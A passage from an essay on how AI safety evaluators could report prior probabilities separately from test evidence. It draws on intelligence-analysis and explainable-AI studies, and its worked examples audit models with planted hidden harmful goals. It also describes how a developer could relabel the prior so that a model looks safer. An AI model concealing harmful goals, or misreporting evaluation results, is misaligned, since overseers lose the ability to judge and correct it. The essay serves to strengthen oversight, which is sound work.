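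A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's likelihood framework, and that nobody can forecast human behaviour as precisely as the framework's ranges suggest. Evaluators who are required to report base rates separately from case-specific evidence might likewise fill in the separate parts with stock phrases, or leave them out.

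Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. By reliability they mean how little a judgment depends on the analyst's prior, and they propose measuring it by how much the judgment would change if the analyst had started with no view. If the two evaluators who both report a 2% chance of dangerous goals had started with no view, the one without an audit would report 50%, and the one with a clean audit would report 7.5%.

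The overseers also differ in how much new evidence would change their estimates. Suppose each can commission the audit that passes 8% of dangerous models and 98% of harmless ones. One model has already passed this audit, and we assume as before that it would pass again with probability 90% if it is dangerous and 99% if it is harmless.

| Model now rated at 2% | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
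| Never audited | 0.17% | 48% |
| Has passed this audit once | 1.8% | 17% |

The audit is far more useful for the model that has never had one, which the overseer could not have known from the 2%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also describe decisions that depended on such distinctions. In 2007 the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that analysts could not find the programme's other parts. He therefore reported low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike. In 2011 the head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that bin Laden was in a particular compound at 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, had the same evidence about the compound but said 60%. When President Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes,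 whereas he remembered the mistakes over Iraq. These accounts come from Hayden's and Morell's memoirs, which may make the events seem tidier than they were.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether such distinctions matter to decision-makers more generally. They gave 223 students at the US National War College, mostly mid-career officers and officials, three imaginary decisions, including whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. The description gave a 60% or 75% probability that hostages were there, and separately stated whether analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their view. The researchers varied each statement at random.

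All three statements affected the answers. The prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether participants wanted to wait. When further study could change the estimate, support for waiting averaged 5.2 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study was unlikely to change it, support averaged 5.0 if the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.3 if they did not. Participants produced this sensible pattern without being told how to use the statements.

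The statement about reliable evidence, the closest to a prior-evidence split, mattered most to whether participants thought the decision would be hard to defend publicly. Its effect on whether they would approve the action narrowly missed statistical significance. The source of an estimate should not matter to someone who must act immediately, but many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete evidence. That concern applies to regulators who might block a company's product because of how other companies' models behaved.

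The experiment shows that officials notice separate statements and respond to them differently. It does not show that separate statements improve their decisions, because the scenarios had no correct answers and every participant received all three statements. Comparison with a group given a single confidence rating would have shown whether dividing the rating made a difference.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences between the ratings varied consistently from question to question. So untrained people can tell the three kinds of confidence apart, although, as with other self-reports, their ratings of how much evidence they had might not match what their forecasts were based on.

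In a study by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather information, than those who received them in words. This is evidence against the common objection that numbers push leaders into rash action by making guesses look scientific. But when people had to produce probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. This suggests that false precision is a greater danger for the evaluator who writes a split than for the overseer who reads it.

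### Displays that show the weight of evidence

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that explains a classifier's prediction by showing the prior log-odds and then how much each feature of the case adds or subtracts. For a patient with a fever, it would show how common flu is and, separately, how strongly the fever points to flu. Most explanation tools account only for the final probability, which combines the two. The researchers chose the separate display partly because people so often neglect base rates.

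They then interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners as they used the tool. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. The researchers recommend a good tutorial even for experienced users. If practitioners have this trouble, an official with no training in classifiers will need more than a labelled bar on a chart. With ten interviews and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the display improves decisions.

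Le, Miller and colleagues measured decisions in *Towards the New XAI*. In two experiments, people recruited online judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, some saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and the rest saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a recommendation.

People who saw the evidence for every price range made the most accurate decisions. They followed the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw its recommendation, but rejected slightly more of its correct answers. An AI safety report could likewise show how well the test results fit each serious possibility, such as a model that is harmless, one that is reckless but has no hidden goal, and one that is hiding a harmful goal. A report that gives only the evidence for its own conclusion resembles the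 displays that did worse.

We can't learn anything about priors from the experiment, because the researchers balanced the data so that each price range was equally common. In AI safety, the prior may be the larger part of the judgment. People who saw all the evidence also relied more on it and less on their own background knowledge. This did no harm when the three price ranges were equally common, but when a danger is rare, it could encourage people to neglect the base rate.

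The display could also have exaggerated the evidence. The software treated the features of a house as independent, but two of them, the quality of construction and the quality of the kitchen, probably go together. It could therefore have counted much the same favorable evidence twice, as radiologists do when they count a shadow twice. Readers can't detect this from a chart that shows each weight separately.

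### Choosing what to call the prior

The studies in court, medicine and software mostly involve honest mistakes. A developer that wants approval for its model also has a reason to divide prior from evidence in whatever way makes the model look safest. Suppose the developer starts with a 5% probability that the model has dangerous goals. An early test gives a result that is five times as probable if the model is dangerous, and the model later passes the audit, a result with a likelihood ratio of 1/12.25.

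| What the report calls the prior | Prior | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations before any test | 5% | −3.9 decibans | 2.1% |
| Expectations after the early test | 21% | −10.9 decibans | 2.1% |

Both rows are mathematically correct. But the lower row counts the bad result as part of the base rate, so a developer using it could truthfully report that testing cut the odds of danger by more than a factor of twelve. With the upper row, the developer would have to report a factor of about 2.5. A developer could also do the reverse and count a reassuring old record as new evidence.

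Mackor and Prakken recommend that a forensic expert whose choice of hypotheses produces a high likelihood ratio and a low prior should say so. AI evaluators could go further and record the prior on a fixed date before the first test, so that every later result has to be counted as evidence. The overseer would still need to see all the results, because a recorded prior would not reveal a test that the developer left out.

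A developer has at least as much room to manipulate an undivided report, because the reader cannot see where the base rate ends and the case-specific evidence begins. The risk of manipulation is therefore more a reason to regulate the split than to avoid it. The chance of misreading is a better argument for caution. It supports giving overseers the combined estimate along with its parts, since leaving people to combine the parts themselves has worked badly in court experiments and in radiology.

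### What evaluators are now advised to disclose

In July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advised evaluators, on behalf of an international network of government AI bodies, to publish as much as they safely can. It says they should at least explain what question a test is meant to answer, how the test works, which model version and settings they tested, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest.

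Much of this would help an overseer find the weak part of a safety judgment. The institute asks evaluators to justify their choice of measure, say how far people checked any automated grading, and describe where the results may not apply. If conflicts of interest were disclosed, readers would also know to look harder at how a developer chose its prior. METR's reviewers could object to one numbered step in Anthropic's argument while accepting its conclusion, and disclosures like these would give other outsiders more to examine.

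But the institute does not advise evaluators to state a prior or a likelihood ratio. Its advice covers the test result, and an overseer also has to decide what that result implies about the danger. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the institute wants the report to include a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval shows how the score might vary with a different set of similar questions, but not how often a dangerous model would get such a score or how probable the danger seemed beforehand.

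The same statistical method can supply part of what is missing. In the earlier sample report, the audit passed 4 of 50 models with planted goals, a rate of 8% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. If the prior is 20% and we still assume that 98% of harmless models pass, a clean audit would put the probability of dangerous goals between 0.8% and 4.6%. Reporting this range guards against false precision better than writing "−10.9 decibans", but it leaves out doubt about the prior and about whether planted goals resemble real ones.

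The US intelligence directive requires more on this point. Analysts must say how far a judgment depends on assumptions, what would change it, and how it differs from earlier judgments on the same subject. AI evaluators could adopt all three requirements without quantifying anything. An overseer would then learn, for example, that the verdict depends on the new model resembling its predecessors, and that a single case of deliberate concealment would overturn it.

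The Canadian institute advises evaluators to share dangerous test questions and methods for breaking a model's safeguards only with trusted bodies. Evaluators can mostly follow this advice and still report the prior separately from the evidence. They can publish "4 of 50" and "49 of 50" without revealing any questions, and a government body with access to the full test can check the counts.

Evaluators have not yet agreed on how closely a test should connect to a judgment of risk. UK AISI lists as one of the network's open questions whether evaluations should use risk models, which are theories of how what a test measures could lead to real harm. Some evaluators already use them, but many benchmarks measure only an ability. An evaluator using one of those benchmarks would have to name the dangerous outcome before anyone could give it a prior probability or say how strongly a score counts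 for or against it.
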